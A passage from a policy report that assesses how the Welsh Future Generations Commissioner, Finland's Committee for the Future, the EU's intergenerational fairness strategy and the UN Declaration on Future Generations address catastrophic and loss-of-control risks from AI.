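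The Act's duties fall on Welsh public bodies, and none of them builds frontier AI. So even if the office passes the test for mandate on a generous reading, it has almost nothing to use that mandate on. The seven goals also focus on other concerns. The Act defines "resilient", for example, in terms of healthy ecosystems and the capacity to adapt to change, such as climate change, rather than the ability to withstand catastrophes.

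### Expertise and speed

The office's strengths are persuasion and public policy. Howe had been a councillor, a deputy police and crime commissioner and a government adviser. Walker ran an agency that supports co-operatives and before that led policy and campaigns for the Trades Union Congress in Wales. This experience is useful for convincing a council to pay its cleaners properly, but it would not help much with judging a developer's evidence that its model is safe.

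Walker's team supports Hwb Dyfodol ("Futures Hub"), a network for studying the future that had more than 90 members by mid-2026. The network helps with the report on future trends that Welsh ministers must publish within a year of each election. Its members could write a scenario in which an AI-designed virus reaches Cardiff, but they would need help from people who test AI models, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, to find out whether current models make that scenario plausible.

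The office can comment on AI quickly, since Walker needed nobody's permission to call for a pause. Its formal reports are much slower, and the next Future Generations Report will come out in 2029, four years after the last. If METR's trend continued, the time horizons of AI models would double about 13 times between the two reports. Serious work on AI would have to rely on warnings and short briefings, with a staff member following the subject every month.

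### The calls to review the Act

The Welsh office has done best on durability. A new government took office after the May 2026 election with Plaid Cymru's manifesto as its programme. Plaid had promised to review the Act and to work with the commissioner so that the law delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Walker is due to serve until 2030, whereas Hungary's ombudsman lost his independence after a change of government.

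Walker had already asked for a review in his 2025 report. In March 2026 the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee, which had examined how well the law was working, also recommended one, with cross-party support. The committee thought the commissioner's team offered good value for money.

Reviewers will mostly look at familiar problems. In his briefing, Walker complains of public bodies that set objectives and then ignore them, and of too many overlapping partnerships. According to his summary, the committee's report connects reform to climate change, the loss of nature, inequality and pressure on public services. He also wants a national conversation about the future people hope for, like the one that preceded the original Act, but voters are more likely to raise hospital waiting times there than AI-designed pathogens.

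A review could still add something useful on extreme risk without giving the office dangerous new powers. The Senedd could require ministers to cover catastrophic risks from technology in each report on future trends, and ask the commissioner to comment on whether their plans are adequate. Ministers would then have to find out what the UK government was doing about these risks and could press for more, though Wales would have no more control over the risks themselves. The change would need only a small amendment and perhaps one or two specialists, and would be unlikely to provoke the resentment that ended Israel's commission.

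Stronger powers over data centres would be riskier for the office. A trade union official has already accused Walker of dismissing economic growth as a 20th-century idea. Walker replied that he supports growth that benefits people and the planet, but objects to pursuing GDP at any cost. If he could block billions of pounds of investment, such disputes would be far more serious, and ministers who now praise the office might question whether they need it.

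In May, Walker suggested that the Senedd create a Committee for the Future that could hold inquiries into emerging risks, commission studies of new technologies and question the first minister. His main model was Finland, whose parliament has had such a committee since 1993. This may suit AI better than a stronger commissioner would, because elected members can call for evidence on subjects that Wales does not control and would be harder for the UK government to ignore than an appointed official.

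## Finland's Committee for the Future and technology foresight

Finland's Committee for the Future, which Derek Walker held up as a model for Wales, counts anticipating new technology among its key duties, whereas Walker has to interpret a law on sustainable development broadly to cover AI. Since 2012 the committee has paid researchers to develop a method for ranking the technologies most likely to change society. AI had no entry of its own in their first ranking, in 2013, but came first in the second, in 2018.

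The committee has 17 members of parliament. In its *Agenda 2030 Reports and Future Reports in the parliamentary term 2015–2018* (2018), it describes itself as a think tank that does not usually handle legislation. At least once a term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. It deals with the prime minister rather than a departmental minister. According to the Parliament of Finland's web page *Committee for the Future*, members put most of their effort into projects they choose themselves. They could therefore start an inquiry into AI and human extinction if enough of them wanted one.

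### How the rankings work

Ville Vähämäki, the MP who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies, challenged researchers to build a tool that could rank emerging technologies and keep the ranking up to date. The futurists Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi developed the main elements of the method, the Radical Technology Inquirer. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, explain how the 2018 version worked:

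1. Volunteers in a social media group posted news of technical advances. The researchers kept 1,600 links, which came from 213 people.
2. The researchers sorted the news into 100 "anticipated radical technologies". Each is a bundle of solutions to the same problem, such as autonomous cars and trucks.
3. They divided organised life into 20 areas, including health care, logistics and power structures. For each area they described the main way of meeting people's needs today and a possible challenger. In passenger transport, the challenger to the private car is a driverless service.
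4. Linturi and Kuusi scored each technology's potential effect on each area by 2037, using only the values 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. A technology got 20 points if the challenger could not exist without it. The volunteers and expert panels reviewed the 2,000 scores.
5. They added up each technology's 20 scores and multiplied the sum by its maturity. Maturity runs from 1, for a published theoretical model, to 7, for competing products with growing demand.

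These were the top five in 2018:

| Technology | Sum of effects | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| DNA reading and writing | 90 | 7 | 630 |

Adding up the scores from each area favours technologies that are useful in almost all of them. Cloud computing totalled 399 points without scoring 20 in any area, while curing and preventing dementia scored 20 for health care but totalled 132.

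Linturi and colleagues admit that the ranking depends heavily on two people's judgement. They defend this by arguing that no expert knows every sector, and that separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn to use the same scale. The defence is fair, but the totals are still less exact than they look, and the researchers call the order merely indicative.

### How the judgements on AI look now

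*100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), the English edition of the 2013 study, ranked extremely dense computer processors first. Neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI models, appeared only in an entry on predictive analytics, which ranked 66th. Several uses of AI ranked much higher, with self-driving cars 10th, pattern recognition 25th, and automatic speech recognition and translation 29th.

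The researchers noticed what AI might do but did not foresee how much these uses would come to rely on one technique. Their scoring made the mistake worse because they had split AI across many entries, and a technology that affects every area of life ranks at the top only if it is counted as one technology. Their first choice looks wiser, since today's AI models need enormous computing power.

*Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi, 2016), a follow-up to the 2013 ranking, gave AI its own chapter. It also found that the 25 technologies with the highest scores in 2013 had matured faster on average than the rest. This is encouraging, but Linturi was checking a ranking he had helped to make, and the check provides little information about what the first list left out.

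The 2018 ranking was a much better forecast. It placed neural networks first by 285 points, two years before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. They scored at least 3 in every area and the full 20 for automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. The researchers had recognised that AI would be a general-purpose technology, which matters more than whether each score was right.

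Linturi and colleagues were worse at predicting how AI would affect their own work. In their 2022 paper, they rejected using AI in the method because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs. Four years later, Linturi and Maria Höyssä co-wrote a new edition with others that used generative AI in most steps.

The full editions are also published far apart. Vähämäki warned in the first that its results would be wrong within six months or a year, but the second came out five years later and the third eight years after that.

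### The AI that gave evidence

In April 2021 the committee questioned GPT-3 while preparing an opinion on the EU's foresight work. Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021) describes how the committee's experts had created two characters for GPT-3, Muskie and Saara. MPs asked questions aloud and then by chat, and the experts typed them on a shared screen. The discussion covered the causes of poverty, unemployment, education and the role of technology in sustainable development. At the end, members discussed AI as both an opportunity and a threat.

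The committee wanted to see how GPT-3 handled difficult questions and whether it could supply arguments and counterarguments as human experts do. Unlike a human expert, GPT-3 had no reputation to lose if it misled parliament. But the hearing was well timed as a demonstration, because these MPs saw a language model's abilities more than a year and a half before ChatGPT made the technology familiar.

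The committee promised further experiments and a report written entirely by AI. It followed the hearing with a project, *The status and uses of discursive AI*, which covered deepfakes, AI posing as people on social media, and the possible use of AI in foresight. In 2022 it published a book by Finnish AI researchers. According to the committee's English summary, *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), the book assesses the threats and opportunities of AI and reproduces the conversations with GPT-3. That October, at a summit of similar committees from other parliaments, Linturi (2022), in *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*, presented a speech for which one AI product wrote the text, another made the illustrations and a third provided a face and voice.

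Since then, the committee has mostly explored AI as a tool for its own work. A pilot that began in 2024 used generative AI to study the effects of one technology, humanoid robots. In February 2025 the committee invited Suominen to give expert evidence on how AI could help people study the future (Suominen 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight*). The researchers then applied the pilot's lessons to all 100 technologies. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a history of the method from a European network of parliamentary technology assessors, dates the end of that project to May 2026.

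The resulting report, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), looks ahead to 2045. It has more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which the researchers designed mainly for AI systems to read. MPs can load the material into a chatbot or use a version that Linturi built on ChatGPT, which makes the evidence easier to search. But an MP who asks it about the dangers of AI will get the answer from an AI company's product, and Björkroth and colleagues warn that answer quality varies between models. Careful MPs would still have to check the sources in the appendices.

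### Why a catastrophe would rank low

The 2018 scoring method is poorly suited to extreme risks. Neural networks scored 5 points for safety and security, compared with 20 for autonomous cars. Five points represented an average effect worth €20 to €200 per person a year, or 10 to 100 hours of each person's time.

Averaging makes a rare catastrophe look like a modest running expense, though it is a sensible way to measure cheaper deliveries or shorter journeys. Covid cost the British government about £4,500 per person in 2020. If a technology created a 1% chance each year of another disaster that expensive, the average cost would be £45 per person a year, well within the five-point band.

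The maturity multiplier creates a bigger problem. If scientists published a sound theoretical design for an AI system that could escape human control, but nobody had built it, its maturity would be 1. Even if Linturi and Kuusi gave it 20 points in each of the 20 areas, it would score only 400, one point more than cloud computing. Yet a government would most want to act at this stage, before anyone builds the system.

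Two more rules would lower the score. The researchers gave no points without tangible evidence of an effect, and there is little such evidence for an unprecedented disaster before it happens. They also left out indirect effects, such as an AI model that might speed up biological research, which might then help someone make a weapon.

These choices are reasonable for a tool meant to help legislators plan infrastructure, education and regulation, and are a problem only if someone reads the ranking as a list of dangers.

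The committee has taken an interest in disasters. It published a volume on "black swans", rare events that take people by surprise, in 2013, and commissioned a study of pandemic technologies after Covid arrived. But its work on AI has dealt mainly with economic and social change, including jobs, skills and false information. One of the 20 areas, "existential meaning", concerns finding a purpose in life rather than human survival.

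The official summary of the 2026 edition gives transport, logistics, health care, information and power structures as examples of what may change. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control over AI. The appendices may discuss such dangers, but the summary does not list them among the project's goals.

### Foresight without an owner

Foresight helps legislators consider a wider range of possibilities, while risk management makes someone responsible for acting. Suppose the committee learned that AI models might soon help amateurs make dangerous viruses. A foresight team would describe the danger, estimate when it might arrive and list the laws that might need to change. Under a risk-management system like Toby Ord's three lines of defence, a named minister would be responsible for responding. Risk managers need foresight to know which dangers to prepare for, but ministers can leave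 even an excellent foresight report unread.

Linturi and colleagues suggest changes to laws, public funding and education but explicitly leave policymakers to decide whether a transformation is desirable. In discussing that decision, they contrast removing barriers to speed up a transformation with slowing it down to protect established interests. Elsewhere they mention preventing harm, but this contrast omits the best reason to slow down a dangerous AI system, which is that it might kill people. The 2018 edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, also leaned toward speeding up transformation. In its preface, the committee says it wanted to identify 100 legislative objectives that would streamline the adoption of new technologies.

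There is no documented case in which the committee's work changed a law, a budget or the government's position on AI. Linturi wrote in 2016 that some topics from the first report had advanced in government and led to "regulatory changes that open new markets", but he did not name a law or mention AI in that claim.

The committee's influence is easier to trace in other fields. Helsinki used the 2018 report in its long-term city planning. When the European Commission was gathering information on new genetic techniques, Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked the committee whether it had considered the subject recently, which led to a new study in 2020. Experts have also cited the rankings in parliamentary hearings. These examples show that officials and experts used the work, but the paper that reports them has Vähämäki and the committee's senior adviser among its authors.

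Finland's national AI programmes came from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. Its *Leading the way into the era of artificial intelligence* (2019) presents AI as a source of growth and wellbeing. The next programme, described in the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0* (2022), began in 2020, when the economy minister appointed a steering group to speed up the introduction of AI, especially in small and medium-sized companies.

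The committee could help fill the gap without new powers. In its next reply to the government's report on the future, it could ask the prime minister which minister would be responsible if an AI system escaped human control. It would also need to hold hearings between replies, because AI develops far too quickly for one question per parliamentary term to be enough. The committee could keep raising the question, though it could not force the government to appoint anyone.

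## The EU's commissioner and strategy for intergenerational fairness

The European Union placed responsibility for intergenerational fairness inside its executive, whereas Finland's Committee for the Future can question ministers but sits outside the government. Since 2024 Glenn Micallef, a former adviser to Malta's prime minister, has been European Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport. He is one of the 27 members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. On 5 March 2026 the Commission adopted the *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, COM(2026) 110, which he had prepared.

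Micallef has a big advantage over the Welsh commissioner because he votes on what the Commission proposes, and the EU can pass laws that bind any AI company selling in its market. The strategy barely uses this advantage, and the usual excuse is that other officials already regulate AI.

### One commissioner, four subjects

The European Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations* quotes the mission letter in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Micallef for a strategy to ensure that the "interests of present and future generations are respected throughout our policy and law making". That instruction covers laws on AI as well as laws on pensions.

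Micallef's other duties are more specific. According to the European Commission's *Glenn Micallef*, he coordinates annual talks between commissioners and young people, works on artists' conditions and the European model of sport, and is preparing an action plan against cyberbullying. *Youngest EU Commissioner Glenn Micallef Tasked with Reshaping Cultural Agenda* (Tsimitakis, 2024) reports that his task list also included an AI strategy for the cultural sector. He is also supposed to use foresight to identify technologies that will affect future generations, which would include AI systems that people might fail to control. But identifying a technology gives him no authority over it, and the Commission's list of his duties includes no role in enforcing AI law.

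The Good Lobby (2024), a civil-society group, wanted a more senior post and drafted a mission letter for an Executive Vice-President who would chair a group of commissioners on future generations. Micallef instead works under the Executive Vice-President for people, skills and preparedness, according to MaltaToday's *Glenn's mission*. Earlier commissioners for culture and youth were also responsible for education, but Agence Europe's *Maltese Glenn Micallef appointed European Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness* reports that education went to another commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu. So even retraining workers whose jobs AI changes is mainly someone else's responsibility.

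Combining future generations with youth gives the subject a constituency, because young people, unlike people born in 2150, can attend meetings and complain when a commissioner lets them down. But it also makes it easy for officials to treat the two groups as one. In *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*, Singh (2026) reports that Micallef warned, when presenting the strategy, that young people were becoming a minority in an ageing Europe and that others might drown out their voices. This problem is real, but it is a dispute among living people about housing, pensions and jobs. A youth policy could settle it fairly without protecting anyone from an engineered pandemic.

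### How the Commission wrote the strategy

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with the strategy, describes an unusually open process. About 500 people joined a design exercise run by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. A public website collected 179 contributions. A four-week call for evidence drew another 106, including 46 from non-governmental organisations, 28 from citizens, three from research institutions and two from companies.

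The Commission's summary of those 106 replies covers climate, pensions, organic farming, ageism and sport. It does not mention AI, although at least one reply, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, discussed it at length.

The centrepiece was a citizens' panel. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly*, recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly chosen places across the EU, then drew 150 people by lot from those who were interested. A third of the panel were under 29. The members met over three weekends between September and November 2025, twice in Brussels and once online. Interpreters, fact-checkers and a committee of outside experts helped them.

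The panel made 24 recommendations, seven of them about education. Two had AI in their titles, one on preventing damage to employment and living standards and the other calling for boundaries on the use of AI. According to the staff document, members also wanted the EU to mitigate technological risks, ensure responsible access to AI and develop its own AI capacities. A commissioner who wanted to work on catastrophic risk could have cited these views as public support, although they did not amount to a warning about extinction.

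Commission officials grouped the two AI recommendations with six others on food, farming, defence and health. They answered all eight with the same general promise to teach public officials about foresight and use it more in policymaking.

The Commission also did not adopt the panel's boldest idea, an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness that would have permanently represented future generations in EU policymaking. *Reflections from the European Citizens’ Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* (Winzer, 2025) quotes the panel's call for the council, which would have had one chamber of experts and another of randomly selected citizens. In reply, the Commission confirmed that it would keep its Youth Check, an existing procedure for examining how major proposals might affect young people.

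The Commission did pilot a similarly named "Intergenerational Council", in which people of different ages considered the perspectives of future generations and of nature (Bol, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Intergenerational dialogue in support of the design of the Strategy*). The pilot was a format for dialogue, whereas the panel wanted a standing institution. Even the panel's version would have needed help with AI, because its experts were to be specialists in intergenerational fairness. They could have debated how much risk one generation may impose on the next, but not judged whether a particular AI model created that risk.

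### What the text contains on AI

The strategy discusses AI mainly in two places. In a chapter on long-term trends, the Commission says that digital technology, AI and space technology are reshaping education, work, lifestyles and democratic participation. It expects them to widen opportunities, provided people learn new skills, and warns that young workers face less predictable careers. In a later passage, it presents AI as a way to improve wellbeing, support science and make Europe more competitive. It adds that fairness requires broad access to digital infrastructure, training for all ages, especially older people, and innovation that does not "reinforce divides".

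Neither the strategy nor the staff document mentions a catastrophe caused by AI, loss of control over AI, or irreversible damage from it. The strategy comes closest in two neighbouring footnotes. One cites the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as an example of rules that keep AI systems safe. The other records the citizens' wish for boundaries on AI and for less risk.

In the strategy's main text, the Commission warns that growing congestion in space endangers Europe's satellites and security, and it names a proposed law as part of the answer, but it gives no comparable warning about AI.

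In a chapter on the cost of doing nothing, the Commission estimates that inaction on climate change would cut the EU's GDP by at least 7% by the end of the century, a figure it could take from an impact assessment for the 2040 climate target. No official study offers a similar figure for AI, and a percentage of GDP would be a poor measure of human extinction. The Commission could still have explained that some harms from inaction are too large to leave out even if they are too uncertain to calculate.

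### The actions that could reach extreme risk

None of the strategy's 15 actions creates a legal duty for governments or companies. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) explains that a Commission communication sets political direction and has no direct legislative force, though such documents often lead to laws later. Nobody could sue to enforce the plan, even though the Commission calls it an "intergenerational contract". Five of the actions might still be relevant to catastrophic risks from AI.

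The Commission promises to strengthen strategic foresight, partly by publishing a training package for national government officials. It already publishes a foresight report every year, but the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations notes that foresight methods have had limited practical influence so far. More training will not change that unless someone is required to respond to the officials' findings.

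The newer Futures Balance Tool will use AI to help officials analyse the long-term effects of policies. The Commission was still developing it with the UN Beyond Lab when the strategy came out. If an official used it on a law to speed up permits for data centres, a tool that extended current trends might forecast jobs, tax revenue and demand for electricity. It would flag the possibility of someone training a dangerous model there only if its designers had made it look for unlikely outcomes. The official could also ignore the warning, since the strategy does not oblige anyone to use the tool or respond to its results.

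The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies offers the best opening for raising existential risk from AI. The strategy gives this existing advisory body the new task of providing analysis and recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods". The title suggests a report about access and sharing, but it does not prevent the group from asking whether it is fair for one generation to risk the existence of the next. The group could raise that question publicly with the Commission, though it cannot make the Commission act on the answer.

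The Commission also plans an Intergenerational Fairness Index to measure inequalities in opportunity between generations and over time. The index could show that young people are falling behind on housing or wealth, but it would be poor at warning of sudden disasters. It might keep rising while companies built an AI system they could not control, as long as incomes, health and education improved. To warn of such disasters, it would also need to measure preparedness, such as whether governments can detect an engineered virus early.

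Finally, the Commission will publish a progress report in early 2028, partly to inform the EU's contribution to the follow-up to the UN Declaration on Future Generations. This is the only one of the five plans with a deadline. Micallef's term ends in 2029, and the next Commission president could give his successor a different job title, so the report may be the best chance to make any of these plans permanent.

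### What the Centre for Future Generations asked for

The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* shows what a more ambitious plan might have contained. It argues that there is still no science of safe AI, that a few companies outside Europe control the most advanced models, and that EU rules often arrive after a technology is in wide use.

Its organising idea is differential technology development, which means advancing technologies that improve safety before those that could increase danger or concentrate power. For example, a government might fund a system that detects new viruses in sewage before it funds AI models that can design them. The Centre's list of technologies to speed up includes early-warning systems for disease and an industry of independent AI evaluators.

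| The Centre's proposal | What the strategy offers |
|---|---|
| Mandatory assessments of how technology, climate and economic policies affect future generations | The existing Youth Check; no new mandatory assessment |
| An independent agency to enforce digital laws | Nothing |
| A European frontier laboratory for trustworthy AI | Nothing |
| Deliberate choices about which technologies to speed up or restrain | General support for innovation in AI, neurotechnology and quantum technology |
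| Permanent citizens' assemblies that use foresight | Support for citizens' panels and participatory foresight, but no permanent assembly |
| Foresight training for staff across the Commission | A training package for national administrations |

In *Europe is finally thinking about the future*, the Centre for Future Generations praised the citizens' panel and Micallef's success in getting the strategy adopted, but complained that the Commission had treated transformative technologies almost entirely as "economic opportunities rather than governance challenges". Its main example was solar radiation modification, a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, which could affect weather and farming for centuries. It said campaigners could still push for more through the ethics group, the Futures Balance Tool and the 2028 report.

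The complaint is slightly too strong, because the Commission does worry about insecure careers and about older people left behind by digital services. But those problems concern who gains and loses from technology that works, so the Centre is right that the strategy has little on who should decide whether to build a dangerous technology.

The Centre's own submission also combined safety with economic aims. It wanted special zones where data centres could get permits within 180 days, and it warned that Europe would lose money if it automated its economy with foreign AI. Public researchers at its proposed laboratory would have frontier models of their own, and could give European officials the expertise that most future-generations institutions lack. But they would also be one more group building such models, and the "open research" the Centre wants from them could spread dangerous knowledge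 as well as safety techniques.

### The Better Regulation test

The mandatory assessment was the most practical of the Centre's requests, because the Commission could have introduced it for its own proposals without a new law. Other critics made a similar point.

The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations called the strategy a significant milestone but was surprised that it did not include the citizens' council. It also pointed out that national governments control most of the policy on pensions, housing and tax, while the EU has considerable power over climate, the single market and digital technology. Much of the strategy covers subjects on which the Commission can do little more than encourage others to act. On AI, where it could do much more, the Commission mostly offers skills and access.

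The Jesuit European Social Centre, a Catholic organisation that helped to lead the campaign for a commissioner, raised a more basic objection in *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*: the Commission never defines intergenerational fairness or describes future people as having rights. Micallef acknowledged at the launch that agreeing on a definition had been the hardest part. The missing definition matters for extreme risk because fairness between generations, like the sustainable development principle, does not clearly cover extinction. A definition based on a duty not to do future people serious or irreversible harm would make it easier to include AI catastrophe in the Commission's strategy.

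JESC also proposed testing whether the strategy would change anything by looking at the Commission's upcoming revision of its Better Regulation rules, which determine how officials assess the effects of new EU laws. If the revised rules required officials to assess fairness between generations, every major proposal would have to undergo that assessment. The Good Lobby's *Europe’s first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) criticised Micallef's strategy for not engaging with the revision at all.

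The revision came on 28 April 2026, less than eight weeks after the strategy. The main text of the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) does not mention intergenerational fairness. It promises that new rules will "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations", but only in a passage about making those rules friendly to innovation.

Officials could overlook AI catastrophe at two points in the Commission's procedure. They will begin each impact assessment with a "matrix of key impacts" and concentrate on the effects they consider significant for that proposal. This is a sensible way to shorten long documents, but officials could easily leave out a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance unless the template prompts them to consider it. Extremely urgent proposals can skip the normal procedure, though officials must still produce a short analysis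 within three months. That analysis has to include a check for consistency with climate goals, but it doesn't have to cover technological catastrophe or future generations in general.

The Commission left the details to revised guidelines and templates, which could still include such a question. But the strategy has so far failed JESC's test, based on the April text.

### The AI Act and the missing link

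The best defence of the strategy is that the EU already has a law and an office for dangerous AI. The AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (possible large-scale harm from the most capable models), reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these companies and can demand information and evaluate models itself. The Commission can restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the main enforcement powers took effect a year later under the Act's timetable.

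The Welsh commissioner and Finland's committee do not have these powers, and even Hungary's ombudsman never had them over an AI developer. Giving them to the EU's commissioner for intergenerational fairness as well would make little sense, because companies would then face two supervisors, and the second would have fewer experts. The strategy therefore did not need to propose another AI regulator.

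That explains why the strategy contains no new rules for AI developers, but not why it never mentions the danger. Housing, farming and defence also belong to other commissioners, and the strategy discusses all three. The Commission describes intergenerational fairness as a principle for every EU policy, so it could have presented the AI Act's duties on systemic risk as protection for future generations, as it does with climate law. It cited the Act only once, in a footnote, without mentioning those duties.

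Neither the strategy nor the published list of Micallef's responsibilities creates a formal link between his portfolio and the AI Office. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen is responsible for AI policy. Like any commissioner, Micallef can raise the subject when the commissioners meet to take decisions together, but he has no obligation to request briefings from the AI Office, and it has no obligation to provide them.

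A link would not require a new law. The AI Office could tell the ethics group which severe risks it finds in current models, and the group could advise on how much of that risk a generation may reasonably impose on its descendants. Micallef's staff could ask the designers of the Futures Balance Tool to include the same risks. The Commission decides what the 2028 progress report covers, so it could include the results there.

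## The UN Declaration on Future Generations, the proposed envoy and the AI panel

All 193 UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The European Commission's 2028 progress report will contribute to a UN review of the Declaration. Existential-risk researchers had hoped that the Declaration would commit governments to preventing human extinction, but the final text mentions neither extinction nor AI. The UN has not appointed the envoy who would have promoted the Declaration. It has created a scientific panel and an international forum on AI, but neither seems to have a formal link to the work on future generations.

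### What the advocates wanted

In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report marking the UN's 75th anniversary. He proposed a declaration on future generations and an envoy to speak for them. He also suggested that the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had overseen decolonisation and had been idle since 1994, could look after the interests of people not yet born. The report mentioned existential risk three times and called for an effort to better define and identify such risks.

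Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, set out what the declaration should contain. One of the four was Toby Ord, who had led the *Future Proof* report in Britain. They wanted a short text, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has fewer than 1,800 words. To keep it short, they proposed covering only issues on which today's choices will last far into the future, will matter a great deal there and are still under our collective control. They settled on four:

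- a sustainable planet
- responsible development of emerging technology
- management of existential risks
- long-term development

They named advanced AI and biotechnology as the technologies of most concern. They suggested that new institutions might collect expert knowledge about such technologies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.

They gave two reasons for putting existential risk before the UN. Every country benefits when one country prevents a global catastrophe, so each has an incentive to spend too little and rely on the others. Future generations also stand to lose the most and cannot object. A declaration therefore "should not assume that future generations have the opportunity to live and thrive". That wording would have clearly included extinction in the duty to future people, unlike the sustainable development principle.

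Two months later, Guterres adopted much of this in a UN policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). He suggested that governments recognise "existential threats" and "catastrophic risks", commit to the continued existence of humanity, and list the safe development of technology among the issues that most affect future people. He had some support from diplomats. In 2022 the ambassadors of Fiji and the Netherlands, who were leading the consultations, wrote that present generations must prevent developments that could threaten the survival of future ones, and included new technologies among the dangers.

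### How the text changed

Existential risk dropped out before anyone had drafted the declaration. According to the UN's *Declaration on Future Generations Summary of dialogues* (2023), governments mostly wanted to talk that spring about poverty, reform of the global financial system and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Some worried that looking after future people would take resources from living ones. Later that year, the UN's *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations* listed nine guiding principles, none of which named existential risk. The one on technology was about closing digital divides, the gaps in access within and between countries.

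These priorities were reasonable for governments of poorer countries. Most people born this century will be born in countries that are now low- or middle-income, so a clinic or a school built there today helps future generations too. But the negotiators kept only development aid and dropped protection from extinction, which is a different task.

They started work on a full text in March 2024 with the UN's *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The draft went through three numbered revisions and further wording changes before leaders adopted the UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The table compares some of the main stages, including the second revision, the UN's *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*.

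| Subject | Guterres's brief, March 2023 | Zero draft, March 2024 | Second revision, July 2024 | Final text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Safe development" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" | "Responsible and ethical use" |
| Extreme risk | "Existential threats" and "catastrophic risks" | "Future global shocks" | "Future global shocks and crises" | "Future global shocks, crises and challenges" |
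| Reference to the Global Digital Compact | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Special envoy | Endorse the appointment | Encourage it | Request it | Take note of the proposal |
| Follow-up | A commission, forum or regular meeting | Possibly an annual forum | Possibly a meeting every five years | One review meeting |

Governments were negotiating the Declaration at the same time as the Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement on digital policy that has better international governance of AI as one of its five objectives. The Declaration's zero draft and first two revisions promised to manage the risks of new technology "as outlined in" the Compact. The UN's *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* dropped those words, which were the Declaration's only direct connection to the UN's work on AI.

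Negotiators also dropped the reference to nuclear weapons from the Declaration. The third revision spoke of "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons". According to Surasky's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the 9 September version strengthened this to a goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, but the diplomats in charge warned that the wording depended on other negotiations. The final text promises peace without mentioning nuclear weapons.

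The final declaration also dropped some of the zero draft's language on rights. The draft referred to "the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity", and the final text refers to their "opportunity" to do so. The change makes it harder for campaigners to argue that a reckless AI company violates a right that governments have already recognised.

The remaining text is vague enough to include AI. Governments promise to mitigate the risks of "existing, new and emerging technologies", develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" and invest in preparing for shocks. A minister could cite all three promises to justify testing frontier AI models, but could also claim to have kept them by only holding earthquake drills and teaching people to avoid online fraud.

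The Declaration's definition of future generations is less helpful. It describes them as the generations that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet". This presupposes that somebody will, an assumption Hale and colleagues had warned against.

They had also warned negotiators against turning the text into a list of favourite causes. The many final pledges include ones on physical education and the return of *objets d'art* to their countries of origin. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* had complained that most of the commitments, though all desirable, had little to do with existential threats.

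The omission is less complete if one reads the Declaration with the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which it is annexed, because the Pact's introduction warns of rising catastrophic and existential risks. Governments were willing to use these words in 2024, but they left them out of the Declaration, even though future generations have the most to lose.

### The price of consensus

The UN wanted every government to agree to the Declaration on Future Generations, which gave each of them a chance to weaken it. Diplomats put the third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a draft passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Surasky reports that several delegations and one group of countries objected to various paragraphs. The next version still left two delegations unhappy with a total of four paragraphs. Surasky predicted that the declaration would be weak.

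On the day of adoption, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed an amendment against interference in national sovereignty. The Pact and its annexes passed by consensus anyway, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024). Governments that object to outside interference are unlikely to welcome a UN official who comments on their AI policies.

Even a bolder text would not have been legally binding. Hale and his co-authors hoped for a slower effect, like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which later inspired treaties, courts and national laws. This process takes decades and works best when the original text names what later lawyers want to protect. A lawyer looking for a duty to prevent extinction would do better with a 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. That declaration says that technological progress should not compromise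 the preservation of the human species.

### An envoy without a post

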